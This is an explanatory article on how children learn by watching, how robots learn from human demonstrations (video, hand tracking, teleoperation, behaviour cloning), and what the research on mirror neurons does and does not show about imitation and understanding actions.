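# Mirror neurons, human learning by observation, and machine learning from demonstration

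## What a watcher has to work out

Observational learning means learning to do something by watching someone else do it. It is a form of social learning, which *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (Whiten and Rutz, 2025) defines as learning from others rather than through one's own efforts alone. The demonstrator performs the act, and the observer, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, learns from it. Psychologists study how children and animals learn this way, neuroscientists look for the brain mechanisms behind it, and engineers try to build robots that can learn a task from recordings of people doing it.

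All of this work draws on the argument that people learn a great deal by watching others, so machines should be able to learn from human demonstrations. Skild AI, a robotics company, argues in *Learning by watching human videos* (2026) that nobody learns to make tea from a list of the forces to apply to a kettle. People watch, understand the intent and map the movements onto their own bodies, and the company says robots could do the same with the enormous amount of video already on the internet. The argument often relies on mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an act and when it observes another performing the same or a similar act. Neuroscientists disagree about what mirror neurons do, and researchers also disagree about whether training a network on recordings resembles human imitation.

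The evidence that young children learn by watching is stronger. In *Observational Learning and Generalization in Infant Grasps of Novel Tools*, Danforth, Hirtle and colleagues (2026) gave 75 infants aged 13 to 19 months a spatula-shaped tool. At first the infants spent 57% of their holding time gripping the narrow end and 27% gripping the wide end. Some of them then watched an adult hold the wide end and use the narrow end to push pom-poms out of a tube. Those infants gripped the wide end more often than the others when a puzzle box required it. Every infant also saw an adult work the box twice, so the difference between groups reflects the added effect of the earlier demonstration. The infants applied what they had learned to a tool of another colour, but had less success with one that differed in both colour and shape.

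*Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* cites earlier work that describes imitation as faster than training by reward and safer than trial and error. These advantages don't show an engineer how a child gets from seeing an act to performing it.

### A child and a tight jar

A two-year-old watches an adult open a tight jar. The child sees a pair of hands, a lid going round, and then an open jar with a snack inside. To open the next jar, the child has to supply the rest:

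- which of its own movements match the ones it saw
- what the adult is after
- how hard to grip
- what to do when the lid slips.

Roboticists and psychologists call the matching of movements the correspondence problem. Its difficulty depends on the act. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, separates "transparent" acts, which people can see themselves perform, from "opaque" ones such as facial expressions, which they cannot. Opening a jar is transparent because the child can compare its own hands with the adult's. The comparison still takes some work because the adult's hands are bigger and, if the adult sits across the table, the child sees them from the opposite side.

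The movement is also more complicated than it looks. Kaplan, Kasaba and colleagues (2023) explain in *How mothers help children learn to use everyday objects* that one hand has to steady the base while the other twists left, lets go, takes hold again and twists further left. In *Learning the designed actions of everyday objects* (2020), researchers encouraged 115 children aged 11 to 37 months to open containers. Children began to twist lids well before they could get them off, and the younger ones often turned the lid to the right, or back and forth. Very large lids were hard for small hands, and big tubs with pull-off lids required new ways of steadying the base, such as holding the tub against the chest. In such cases, copying the adult's movement exactly may not work for the child's body.

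The watcher must also work out the adult's goal, which could be the snack, the open jar, or the twisting itself if this is a game. Psychologists have different terms for what an observer may take from a demonstration. Imitation is copying the form of another's movements, so a child who imitates holds the base and twists as the adult did. Emulation is reproducing the result by any movements, so a child who emulates might clamp the jar between its knees and pull on the lid with both hands. In stimulus enhancement, the observer is drawn to an object because another individual handled it, then discovers what to do without copying the movements or the result. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* adds a further possibility, that the observer learns how the object works (this part turns) without learning anything from the demonstrator's movements.

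All of these can end with an open jar, so experimenters can't tell from success alone what the child learned. They therefore train demonstrators to reach the same result in two different ways, then check whether each group of observers uses the method it saw. Whiten and Rutz list this "two-action" design among the field's standard tools.

How hard to grip is something the child can barely see at all. Roberts, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Touch and manual action in chemotherapy-induced peripheral neuropathy*, break down the forces. Each finger pushes inward, towards the centre of the lid, and this push creates the friction that lets the finger turn the lid without sliding over it. In the usual textbook approximation a finger holds as long as

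T ≤ μN

where N is the inward push, T is the turning force along the edge of the lid, and μ is a number for how well skin grips that surface. A tighter lid needs a larger T and therefore a larger N. Dry skin lowers μ, which also calls for a firmer push. A hand squeezing gently and a hand squeezing hard can look much the same from across a table.

When the push is too weak, the lid slips. The skin senses this as pressure and vibration, and the nervous system uses those signals to adjust the muscles. Roberts and colleagues studied people whose chemotherapy had damaged the nerves that carry such signals. Of 23 with numbness or tingling in their hands, 13 reported difficulty opening a jar or bottle. The sample is small and self-selected, and the questionnaire's wording attributed the difficulty to weak hands, so the figure can't separate the effect of lost touch from that of lost strength. It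 is consistent with the idea that the hand keeps correcting its grip as it works. The child can't learn those corrections by watching an adult whose lid never slipped, and has to learn them by handling the lid.

Children seldom have to learn by sight alone, though. Kaplan and colleagues asked 74 mothers to teach their children to open containers, and counted 1,261 hand actions and 2,058 spoken prompts. Mothers of one-year-olds demonstrated the action, held the base steady or left the lid partly open. Mothers of children between 18 and 24 months gave more of their help in words ("twist, twist, twist"). They tended to step in when a child only touched the container, and to hold back once the child began to twist or pull. The study didn't measure how this help affected learning, so it doesn't show how much of it a child needs. But in everyday life, "learning by watching" also includes words,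 an easier version of the task and a teacher who reacts to the learner's last attempt.

### Three recordings of the same jar

A machine usually gets a demonstration, which in robotics means a record of someone doing a task, with or without the actions (the motor commands) that produced it. Records of the same task with the same jar can be very different.

Third-person video, such as footage from a camera on a tripod or a cookery channel's online videos, contains images and perhaps sound. It doesn't record where the fingers are, so software has to estimate their positions from the pixels.

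Egocentric video comes from a camera on the demonstrator's head or body, so the hands and the jar fill much of the frame. Some collections add hand tracking. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes one with 65,400 episodes by more than 600 people. Every frame includes the position and orientation of both hands, plus 22 finger-joint angles per hand. This is much closer to a description of movement, but it describes how a human hand moves. To fit the data to a two-fingered robot gripper, the researchers had to reduce each hand's 22 angles to one number, the width of the gripper's opening.

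Tracking a hand on video introduces errors. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, point out that fingers disappear behind objects, that a single camera judges depth poorly, and that the camera moves with the head. Even perfect tracking would leave out force and friction, so a robot could follow the hand's path and still lose its grip on a lid.

Teleoperation produces the third kind of record. A person remotely controls the robot to open the jar while a computer logs the camera images, the commands sent to the robot and its joint positions. The operator solves the correspondence problem by working out how to make the gripper turn the lid using the controls, so the log holds movements that this robot can perform.

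| What the observer must supply | Third-person video | Egocentric video with tracked hands | Teleoperation log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which movements match | Images of another body | Estimated poses of human hands | The robot's own commands |
| What the demonstrator is after | The visible result, sometimes a caption | The visible result, sometimes a narration | The visible result, usually with a written instruction |
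| How hard to grip | Nothing direct | Finger angles without force | Gripper commands; force or touch only if the robot has such sensors |
| What to do when the lid slips | Only what the camera caught, if a slip happened | The hand's correction, if a slip happened | The operator's corrective commands, if a slip happened |

The teleoperation log is the best of the three on nearly every row, but it still provides less information than the child's fingers. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists touch and examples of failure and recovery among the signals that robot datasets most lack.

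It is also the most expensive, because every hour takes a robot, an operator and someone to reset the scene, as Ye and colleagues note, whereas a person with a head camera can record in any kitchen. Demonstrating by hand is also faster. In *HumanEgo*'s experiments (2026), a person needed about 40 seconds to give a demonstration by hand, and an experienced operator needed about 60 seconds to give one through the robot. Developers therefore accept data that matches the robot less closely in order to get more of it. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, contrast the robot model π0, which learned from about 10,000 hours of teleoperated robot data, with the more recent GR00T N1.7, whose training drew on 20,000 hours of egocentric human video. Skild AI is enthusiastic about video but acknowledges that it lacks force and touch, and adds up to an hour of robot data when it teaches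 its model a new skill.

### From a recording to a policy

Robotics has a compact notation for what the machine does with these records. The state s is the situation at a given moment, including where the jar is, how far the lid has turned and where the gripper is. The action a is the command the robot carries out next. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent perceives to what it does. It is written π(a|s), meaning "the probability of action a given state s". In current systems the rule is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A robot never has the full state, only an observation of it through cameras and joint sensors. Many papers use o for the observation, and s when the difference does not matter.

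A loose jar lid and a stuck one may look identical to the camera but need different actions.

The simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations is supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples that come with the right answer, such as photographs labelled with the objects they show. Behaviour cloning applies this to control, with the recorded states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as the right answers. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average loss, a measure of error, over all recorded pairs (s, a). A common loss is −log π(a|s), which is small when the policy gives the demonstrator's action a high probability. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the assumptions that the demonstrator acted optimally and that the correct action for any given state can be inferred from the demonstration data. The second assumption fails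 for the two look-alike lids unless the robot can sense resistance.

Behaviour cloning also needs the actions, and only the teleoperation log contains them in a form the robot can execute. With either kind of video, someone must first reconstruct the actions or find a method that does not need them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not depend on a demonstrator. The robot acts, receives a reward r, and training strengthens whatever leads to more of it. For the jar, r might be 1 at the moment the lid comes off and 0 the rest of the time. The quantity to maximise is the expected return,

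J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the average over many attempts and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An RL policy can discover how to deal with a slipping lid because it will meet many of them. The price is a great deal of trial and error, possibly with broken glass, and somebody has to write down a reward that captures the task. *LeRobot* (2026) gives the avoidance of both burdens as the attraction of behaviour cloning.

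Engineers use "imitation learning" more broadly than psychologists use "imitation". *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) includes under the term both behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. If a robot worked out that the adult wanted the jar open and then found its own way to open it, psychologists would call that emulation.

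Two kinds of large network appear often in this field. A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "open the jar" and outputs robot actions. According to Kadam and Parsa, developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot data so that it produces actions. Much of that further training is behaviour cloning. The same notation fits the language model if s is the text so far and a is the next token. When a person typed the text, the record contains each of the writer's "actions" in the form the model has to produce, so there is no correspondence problem like the one in the jar example.

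## What mirror neurons respond to

Animals that copy what they see also face the correspondence problem, and mirror neurons looked like a solution to it. If the same cell fires when a monkey picks up a raisin and when it sees a person pick one up, the brain seems to have already linked the observed act to the monkey's own movement. The link's usefulness for copying depends on how closely the two acts must match for the cell to fire.

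### The discovery at Parma

In the summer of 1991, Vittorio Gallese and his adviser Giacomo Rizzolatti, at the University of Parma in Italy, were recording from neurons in macaques while the animals handled objects. According to Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons*, Gallese picked up some of the objects to show them to a monkey before the experiment formally started. Neurons that fired when the monkey grasped the objects also fired when Gallese picked them up. The cells were in area F5, a part of the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Researchers already knew that F5 neurons fire when a monkey grasps, holds or tears something.

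The group published its first results in 1992. The lecture slides *Mirroring and Social Cognition* (Pineda, 2011) report that 87 of the 184 neurons in those results responded to something the monkey saw. Of these, 48 responded to simple things such as food, and the other 39 had more complex responses. For 18 of the 39, the act the monkey saw matched the one it performed. For 11, the two acts were only "logically related", and for 10 there was no match.

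Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues (1996) introduced the name "mirror neurons" in a larger study, *Action recognition in the premotor cortex*. They recorded 532 F5 neurons in two monkeys and found 92 (17%) that fired both when the monkey acted and when it watched an experimenter perform a similar act. Grasping, placing and manipulating were the most effective acts at triggering these neurons. The neurons did not respond to food alone or to a hand alone, and they responded little or not at all to a hand miming a grasp with no object.

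To check whether the cells fired during grasping only because the monkey saw its own hand, the researchers had monkeys grasp in darkness. All 14 neurons they tested this way still fired. Small movements by the monkeys as they watched could also have explained the firing, but recordings from hand and mouth muscles showed no such activity. In addition, none of 49 neurons in the primary motor cortex, which controls the muscles more directly, responded to the sight of an act. Other laboratories later did find mirror responses in primary motor cortex. *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons* (Kilner and Lemon, 2013) reports that one of these laboratories recorded from up to 11 muscles at the same time and still found no muscle activity.

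Researchers have not settled on how common mirror neurons are. Across 11 papers on F5, Kilner and Lemon found shares from 9.8% to 49.8%, with an average of 33.6%. Later papers tend to have higher shares, probably because the researchers first selected neurons that were active during grasping and only then tested them with observed acts.

### How close a match

Gallese and colleagues sorted their 92 cells by congruence, or how closely the observed act that activated a cell matched the performed act that activated it.

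- **Strictly congruent** (29 cells): the two acts matched in kind, such as grasping, and also in manner, such as a precision grip between thumb and index finger.
- **Broadly congruent** (56 cells): the acts had a link but were not identical.
- **Non-congruent** (7 cells): there was no clear relationship.

The broad group is the largest and most varied. One of its cells fired when the monkey used a precision grip but not when it used its whole hand, yet fired when the monkey saw either grip. Another 46 cells fired for one act the monkey performed and for two or more acts it observed. Cells like these could signal to the rest of the brain that someone was handling an object, but not how to place the fingers.

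The sorting also relied on a yes-or-no judgement of whether a cell responded to each act. Pomper, Shams and colleagues object in *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions* (2023) that this ignores differences in firing rate. Suppose a cell fires strongly for lifting and weakly for twisting when the monkey acts, but does the reverse when the monkey watches. A yes-or-no test would miss the reversal because the cell responds to both acts in both conditions.

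### What drives the cells

A mirror neuron can respond to a grasp that the monkey doesn't see. Umiltà, Kohler and colleagues (2001), in *I Know What You Are Doing*, had an experimenter reach for an object either in full view or with a screen hiding the last part of the reach and the grasp itself. The experimenter also mimed both versions with no object there. Of 37 mirror neurons, 19 responded to the hidden grasp, 7 of them as strongly as in full view. The example cells hardly responded when the experimenter mimed behind the screen. The monkey saw the same thing as in a real hidden grasp, but knew there was no object to take.

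Some mirror neurons also respond to sound. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a nut cracking, and Kilner and Lemon cite two studies in which 12.7% and 21.3% of F5 neurons responded to sound. A sound or a hidden grasp can be enough to identify an act, but neither shows what the fingers are doing. These responses are therefore better evidence that the cells register what is happening than that they register how the movement is made.

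Experiments that varied the purpose of a grasp support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Researchers recorded mirror neurons in the inferior parietal lobule, a region connected to F5, while monkeys watched a person grasp an object and then either eat it or put it in a container. In the two papers that Kilner and Lemon summarise, an average of 53% of mirror neurons fired more when the person was going to eat the object, 17% fired more when the person was going to place it, and 30% showed no difference. These neurons may respond to the goal, or to the movement itself, since people grasp the same object slightly differently for different purposes.

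Other experiments kept the act the same and changed its circumstances. Kilner and Lemon collect the results:

| What changed | Neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint (three angles) | 201 | 149 responded more to some views than others, including 60 that favoured a single view |
| Distance | 105 | 28 fired more for acts within the monkey's reach, 27 for acts beyond it, 50 showed no preference |
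| Reward | 87 | 40 fired more when the object brought a reward, 11 when it did not, 36 showed no preference |
| Live or filmed | F5 neurons active in the monkey's own acts | 46.4% responded to live acts, 22.3% to filmed ones |

Early work suggested that distance did not affect the cells' responses, and that the cells responded weakly or not at all to tools. Later experimenters found responses to tools in monkeys that had seen a lot of tool use during training, which suggests that experience affects what the cells respond to. Viewpoint is the factor most relevant to copying, because a cell that responds to only one view can't match the demonstrator's hands when they are seen from other angles.

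### A narrow meaning and a loose one

The meaning of "mirror neuron" broadened as the research spread. In the narrow sense, a mirror neuron is a cell in a motor area that responds selectively to particular acts, whether performed or seen. In the loose sense, it is any cell active both when an individual does or feels something and when that individual sees someone else do or feel the same. Quanta Magazine describes neurons in mice that fired when a mouse fought and when it watched other mice fight. The cognitive scientist Gregory Hickok, a prominent critic of mirror-neuron theories, told the magazine that these fall outside the original definition, which was about motor cells. The neurologist Emily Wu thought it more important to catalogue mirror properties wherever they occur.

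Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues (2022), in *Mirror neurons 30 years later*, favour a broad definition of mirror neurons that includes cells responding to other individuals' emotions and rewards. They acknowledge that far fewer cells in modern recordings would count as mirror neurons under the original criteria.

The loose claim is very likely true but explains little. Anyone who can recognise that she and her neighbour are both opening jars must have something in her brain that represents jar-opening in both cases. Finding those cells would not show how her brain turns the sight of the neighbour's hands into a movement of her own. Explaining imitation requires cells of the narrow kind that also carry details of the movement.

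### The evidence in people

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into a human brain, so most of the human evidence is indirect. The earliest came from studies using transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil against the scalp sends a magnetic pulse into the motor cortex and makes a muscle twitch. A bigger twitch means the pathway to that muscle is more excitable. In 1995 Luciano Fadiga and colleagues found that watching an action raised excitability specifically in the muscles that perform it, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The method can't identify the cells responsible.

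Brain imaging has the same difficulty. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, and each point in the image pools the activity of many neurons. Kilner and Lemon confirm that the human areas active during observation broadly overlap with those where monkeys have mirror neurons. But an area could be active both when a person performs an act and when they see it because it contains separate neurons for each. To get around this, researchers have used the tendency of many neurons to respond less when a stimulus repeats. If the same neurons respond to both performing and seeing an act, the signal should drop when a person performs the act and then sees it. Three of five such studies found this drop. Failing to find it would be hard to interpret, because there is some evidence that mirror neurons in monkeys do not fire less with repetition.

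Roy Mukamel and colleagues reported more direct evidence in 2010, from electrodes in the brains of 21 surgical patients. According to Pineda's slides, the team recorded 1,177 cells while the patients watched and performed grasps and facial gestures. Of these cells, 68 responded both when a patient watched an act and when the patient performed it, with 33 firing more in both cases and 21 firing less in both. The electrodes were in the medial frontal cortex and the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, and did not reach the premotor and parietal areas that researchers had studied in monkeys. The temporal cells might have linked the sight of an act to a memory of having done it. The study shows that people have neurons with mirror properties, but many of them fit the loose meaning of "mirror neuron" better than the narrow one.

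In *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) recorded from two participants who were paralysed in all four limbs. Both had electrode arrays in the hand area of the motor cortex and in the superior parietal lobule, towards the top and back of the brain. The participants either intended to lift, slide or rotate an object with one hand, or passively watched a video of the same action.

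In the motor cortex, far more units responded to intention than to observation. The paper concludes that passive watching produced no mirror-like responses in single units there, but its counts suggest there were a few. The three motor arrays each yielded more than 400 units, of which 7, 18 and 16 responded in both conditions. In the parietal lobule, 76 of 326 units did so in one participant and 61 of 532 in the other. Many of these units were blends of several neurons' signals, so the numbers are not exact counts of cells.

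The team then trained a classifier, a program that learns to tell categories apart, on parietal activity during intended actions. When tested on activity recorded while participants watched actions, it identified which of three actions they were seeing with a peak accuracy of 77% in one participant and 80% in the other. Some information also carried over between the conditions in two of the three motor arrays, though less consistently. The difference from monkeys is therefore one of degree, and the method could explain part of it. The participants couldn't perform the actions, and they watched films, which activate fewer mirror neurons in monkeys than live actions do.

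A follow-up with one participant tested whether watching a movement was enough to produce a response. He was told to make one movement while a video showed a hand making the same movement or a different one. When he only had to make his own movement, the researchers found no parietal units tuned to the video. When he also had to report afterwards what the video had shown, 29 units were tuned to it. In both conditions, activity in the motor cortex followed the movement he was told to make, and fewer than five units there were tuned to the video. If the parietal units mirrored observed movements automatically, they would have responded to the video even when he didn't have to report it.

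### Codes spread over many neurons

Single cells matched less well between doing and seeing an action than early work suggested, so several groups have looked for the match in the combined activity of many neurons. The firing rates of N neurons at one instant define a point in a space with N dimensions. Because the rates tend to rise and fall together, the points stay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions. If doing and seeing use the same patterns of activity, their subspaces should coincide, with an angle near 0° between them. At 90°, the subspaces have no direction in common.

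Zhao and Schieber (2025), in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, had three monkeys reach for, grasp and manipulate four objects, then watch a person do the same. They calculated a separate subspace for every millisecond. The subspaces shifted as the act went on, and those for acting and watching stayed mostly distinct. They then partly aligned the two sets of activity using canonical correlation, which finds the combinations of signals from each set that correlate most strongly. The four movements were related to one another in somewhat similar ways in both conditions, even though the patterns of activity differed.

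Pomper and colleagues had reached a similar result with single neurons. Their monkeys lifted, twisted or shifted objects that looked identical, and a coloured light indicated which action was possible. The team divided the action period into 12 time bins for each of 177 mirror neurons. The neurons' activity distinguished between the observed actions in only 22% of the bins, and in most of those the code differed from the one for performed actions. About 20% of the neurons used the same code for observed and performed actions some of the time, which was more than expected by chance.

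Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recordings in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*. They recorded 433 premotor neurons in two macaques. Of these, 285 were active both when the monkey performed an action and when it watched one, and 148 were active only when it performed one. Each of four objects required its own grip: the whole hand for a large sphere, the fingers without the thumb for a cylinder, a hooked finger for a ring, and a precision grip for a small cube.

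A classifier could use mirror neuron activity to identify which grip the monkey was using or watching. When the monkey was about to act, this information was present as soon as the object appeared, but when it was watching, the information built up only once the experimenter's hand moved. Different neurons carried the information at different times, so a classifier trained on activity early in the reach did poorly on later activity. The neural code became steadier once the hand had closed on the object.

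To measure congruence, the team ranked each neuron's responses to all four grips and compared the rankings over time. By this stricter test, 67 of the 240 mirror neurons analysed (28%) were congruent, compared with the 92% that Gallese and colleagues had called strictly or broadly congruent. Across the population, activity during watching and doing overlapped only partly. The ten dimensions that best described activity during watching accounted for 67% of its variation, but only 27% of the variation during doing. A classifier trained on one condition could still recognise grips in the other from about the middle of the movement onward. When the classifier used raw activity, this depended entirely on the 67 congruent neurons.

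Mirror neuron activity also tracked the position and speed of the hand, both the monkey's and the experimenter's, so it reflected more than the goal of the action. But neurons that were active only when the monkey acted tracked its hand just as well, so this tracking is not unique to mirror neurons. Because each object always went with the same grip, the experiment also can't fully separate a response to the movement from a response to the object.

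### Why overlap is less than copying

Neurons can fire during both doing and seeing without turning a seen movement into the command for it. For example, neuron A might fire when a monkey uses a precision grip and neuron B when it uses its whole hand, while during watching A fires for the whole hand and B for the precision grip. Both neurons are active in both conditions, so the overlap is complete, and a classifier trained on either condition alone would work perfectly in that condition. But if the motor system read the activity during watching the way it reads its own commands, it would produce the wrong grip every time.

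Canonical correlation would find an alignment in this example because it can learn that A and B have swapped roles. It can learn this because the experimenter specifies which seen grip goes with which performed grip, and so supplies the answer to the correspondence problem. A brain could contain a circuit that does the same conversion, but finding the alignment is not evidence that it does.

Unlike in the toy example, some real neurons do share a code between acting and watching. Chatzimichail and colleagues found that the identity of the grip carried over in both directions, but the details of the movement did not. A formula that predicted the experimenter's hand movements from the monkey's neural activity while watching also predicted the monkey's own hand movements from its activity while acting, at least well enough to distinguish the grips. A formula fitted to the monkey's own movements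 failed on activity recorded while it watched. A copying device would need that second direction to work, because it would have to interpret an observed act using the rules for performing one. The team used a simple linear test and measured hand movements and neurons in separate sessions, so a more complicated conversion remains possible.

Copying also requires the signal to reach the muscles, and some evidence suggests that the motor system holds back movement during watching. Kilner and Lemon describe a study in which 17 of 31 F5 neurons that had mirror properties and projected towards the spinal cord became less active than normal while the monkey watched. Bonini and colleagues add that activity in the primary motor cortex during watching looks more like the activity seen when a monkey holds back a movement than when it makes one.

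Before the recordings began, the monkeys in the 2026 study had trained for six to eight months, until their grips hardly varied. Their neurons matched what they saw to movements they already knew well, but a child who has never opened a jar has no such movement to match.

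## Whether mirror neurons explain understanding and imitation

Giacomo Rizzolatti, Vittorio Gallese and their colleagues in Parma proposed that mirror neurons let an animal understand what another is doing. Understanding an act and copying it are different abilities, and there is better evidence that mirror neurons contribute to copying.

### The direct-matching theory

The Parma group's theory is known as direct matching. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, break it down into two steps. Suppose a woman watches her neighbour open a jar. In this theory, her brain first translates the movements she sees into the motor commands she would use to make them herself, although her hands stay still. Those commands then bring back what she knows from having carried them out, that gripping and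 twisting like this opens a jar, and so she understands what her neighbour is doing.

Rizzolatti's group accepted that people can also recognise an act by sight alone. They claimed that only direct matching gives an immediate grasp of its meaning, without reasoning. Rizzolatti and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia later described this as understanding an act "from the inside".

The theory needs a further step to explain how observers recognize intentions as well as acts. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, supporters point to the neurons that fire more when a grasp leads to eating than when it leads to placing the object. They suggest that the motor system stores acts in chains, such as reaching, grasping, and bringing to the mouth. If seeing a grasp activates the observer's own grasp-to-eat chain, the observer can tell that eating comes next.

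All of this assumes that mirror neurons represent an observed act in the same code as a performed one. Pomper and colleagues found such a code in only a minority of cells. They add that even a perfect match would not prove the theory, because it would not show that the monkey had understood anything. To show that, an experimenter would have to alter the neurons' activity and measure the effect on the monkey's understanding. In people, the nearest substitutes are studies of brain damage, limbs missing from birth and magnetic stimulation.

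### What "understanding" means

Researchers have used the word "understanding" in several ways. Rizzolatti and colleagues wrote in 2001 that we understand an action when we map the sight of it onto our own motor representation of it. *Action Understanding* (Lingnau and Downing, 2024) lists this as one of six definitions in the mirror-neuron literature. Taken literally, this definition makes direct matching true by definition, because any match would count as understanding even if the observer could do nothing with it. A fair test has to examine what the observer can tell about the action.

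Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2019), in *Conceptualizing and testing action understanding*, argue that the term covers distinct psychological processes. An observer watching someone with a jar might:

- tell one grip from another (fingertips on the rim, or a palm over the lid)
- name the act (opening a jar)
- infer the intention (getting at the snack).

These abilities probably build on one another. Someone who can't tell what a hand is doing will also struggle to tell why, so an experiment that disrupts how people perceive grips may appear to disrupt how they read intentions.

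### Telling grips apart

Direct matching is the best-supported account here. Heyes and Catmur (2022), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, reviewed a decade of brain-imaging, patient and stimulation studies. They conclude that the brain areas associated with mirror neurons contribute to low-level processing of observed acts, such as distinguishing types of grip, but not to inferring the actor's intentions.

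Some of the evidence comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which repeated pulses can briefly disrupt the brain area under the coil. Michael and colleagues (2014) disrupted parts of the premotor cortex, then showed people videos of hand and mouth actions. Disrupting the hand part impaired judgements about hand actions, and disrupting the mouth part did the same for mouth actions. The tasks, from easiest to hardest, were to recognise the action again, match it to an object, and choose the object that suited the context.

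Michael and colleagues presented the result as evidence that premotor cortex helps people understand actions. Catmur (2014) disagreed in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, because the stimulation had not impaired the harder versions of the task significantly more than the easy one. All three versions require people to perceive the action, so a problem with perception could explain the whole effect. This argument is reasonable, but failing to find a difference in impairment is weaker evidence than showing that the impairment was equal.

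Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022), in *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, designed a task to separate identifying an action from identifying the intention behind it. Their 36 participants read a phrase, then decided whether a photograph of a miming hand matched it. Some phrases described the action ("to turn") and others the purpose ("to open"). In a control task, the photographs showed household appliances. During each trial, the researchers delivered two pulses either to the left inferior frontal gyrus, a part of the frontal lobe that they treat as a key mirror area, or to the top of the head for comparison.

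Compared with pulses to the top of the head, frontal pulses slowed judgements about hands by about 97 milliseconds and judgements about appliances by about 39. Within the hand task, they slowed answers about the action by about 102 milliseconds and answers about the purpose by about 93. How much the pulses disrupted a person's reading of purposes depended on how much they disrupted that person's recognition of actions. This is the pattern to expect if the area helps people see what a hand is doing but contributes nothing extra to working out why.

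However, stimulation can't show that the area under the coil is responsible for the effect. *What neuromodulation and lesion studies tell us* (Keysers, Paracampo and Gazzola, 2018) describes an experiment in which pulses to the hand region of the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, also changed activity in premotor, parietal and even visual areas. Another experiment found that stimulating the somatosensory cortex made people worse at judging the weight of a box from the way someone lifted it. Keysers and colleagues take such results as evidence that touch and motor areas form a single network that helps people perceive actions. A critic could answer that disrupted vision caused some of the impairment.

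### Naming the act

Some of the early support for direct matching came from patients with brain damage. *Vicarious motor activation during action perception* reviews patients with damage to the inferior frontal and premotor cortex. Some had difficulty matching a picture of someone miming a lick to a picture of an ice cream, and others couldn't reliably judge whether a gesture was correct. The review also notes that the actions patients had trouble performing tended to be the ones they had trouble recognising, as the theory predicts.

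But strokes and degenerative diseases rarely damage only the motor system. Vannuscorps and Caramazza point out that many of these patients also have problems with attention, planning or spatial vision. They also cite patients who perform actions badly but recognise them normally. One of them, J.R., had a disease that gradually destroyed tissue in premotor, motor and parietal areas on both sides of the brain. Over three years J.R. increasingly struggled to perform actions, but still recognised them as quickly and accurately as healthy people.

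J.R. had a lifetime of movement to draw on, so a defender of the theory could say that some motor knowledge survived. People born without arms make a better test. In 2016 Vannuscorps and Caramazza reported on five people born with missing or severely shortened upper limbs. In 2023 they added three more and compared all eight with 27 people with typical limbs. Participants watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as playing a guitar. Each clip began at a third of a second and grew longer in 14 steps until the viewer could name the action. The median was 4.3 steps for the group born without typical arms and 4.7 for the comparison group.

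The researchers then replaced the actor with 12 moving dots that marked the main joints. This time, the seven participants who had legs recognised fewer arm actions than the comparison group, with medians of 10 and 14 out of 20. They did as well as the comparison group on leg actions, with medians of 18 and 17. The eighth participant, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the comparison group on both. When participants saw the same arm actions as ordinary mimes, both groups recognised nearly all of them.

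This changed the researchers' minds. Two of the original five had done well with the dots, and in 2016 Vannuscorps and Caramazza had taken this as a sign that vision was enough without motor simulation, even in extreme conditions. They now think that people recognise familiar actions by comparing what they see with visual descriptions in memory, and use their own motor system when the comparison fails. An observer might silently rehearse the movement to remember it for longer, or try it out to discover which action it belongs to. Similarly, some people who lose the ability to read letters by sight can recognise a letter by tracing its shape. Heyes and Catmur report a parallel in speech, with compelling evidence that the motor system helps listeners tell sounds apart in noise.

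One possible reply is that people born without arms become unusually good at recognizing actions by sight, while everyone else relies on motor simulation. Vannuscorps and Caramazza can't exclude this, but they note that it would not explain patients such as J.R., who lost their abilities late in life. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports a related result for people born with facial paralysis. Both studies conclude only that recognition can work well without simulation, which leaves open whether most people use it.

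The limb study also has two limitations. Not all of the eight participants lacked hands, and one had working hands attached just below the shoulders. Earlier tests of speed in single participants had only about a 60% chance of detecting even a large deficit, so they could have missed a modest benefit from motor simulation. The results still rule out the strong claim that people need to simulate an action to recognise it.

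### Inferring the intention

The best-known evidence that mirror areas help people understand intentions is a brain-imaging experiment by Marco Iacoboni and colleagues, *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System* (2005). Twenty-three people watched a hand grasping a cup against an empty background, a scene with no hand in it, or a grasp within a scene that suggested either drinking or cleaning up. The grasps within a scene produced the most activity in premotor areas associated with mirror neurons. The researchers concluded that the motor system automatically predicts what the actor will do next.

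Thompson and colleagues counter that the clips contained different numbers of objects. Seeing an object that a person could pick up can by itself activate motor areas, so the extra activity may have been unrelated to the actor's intentions.

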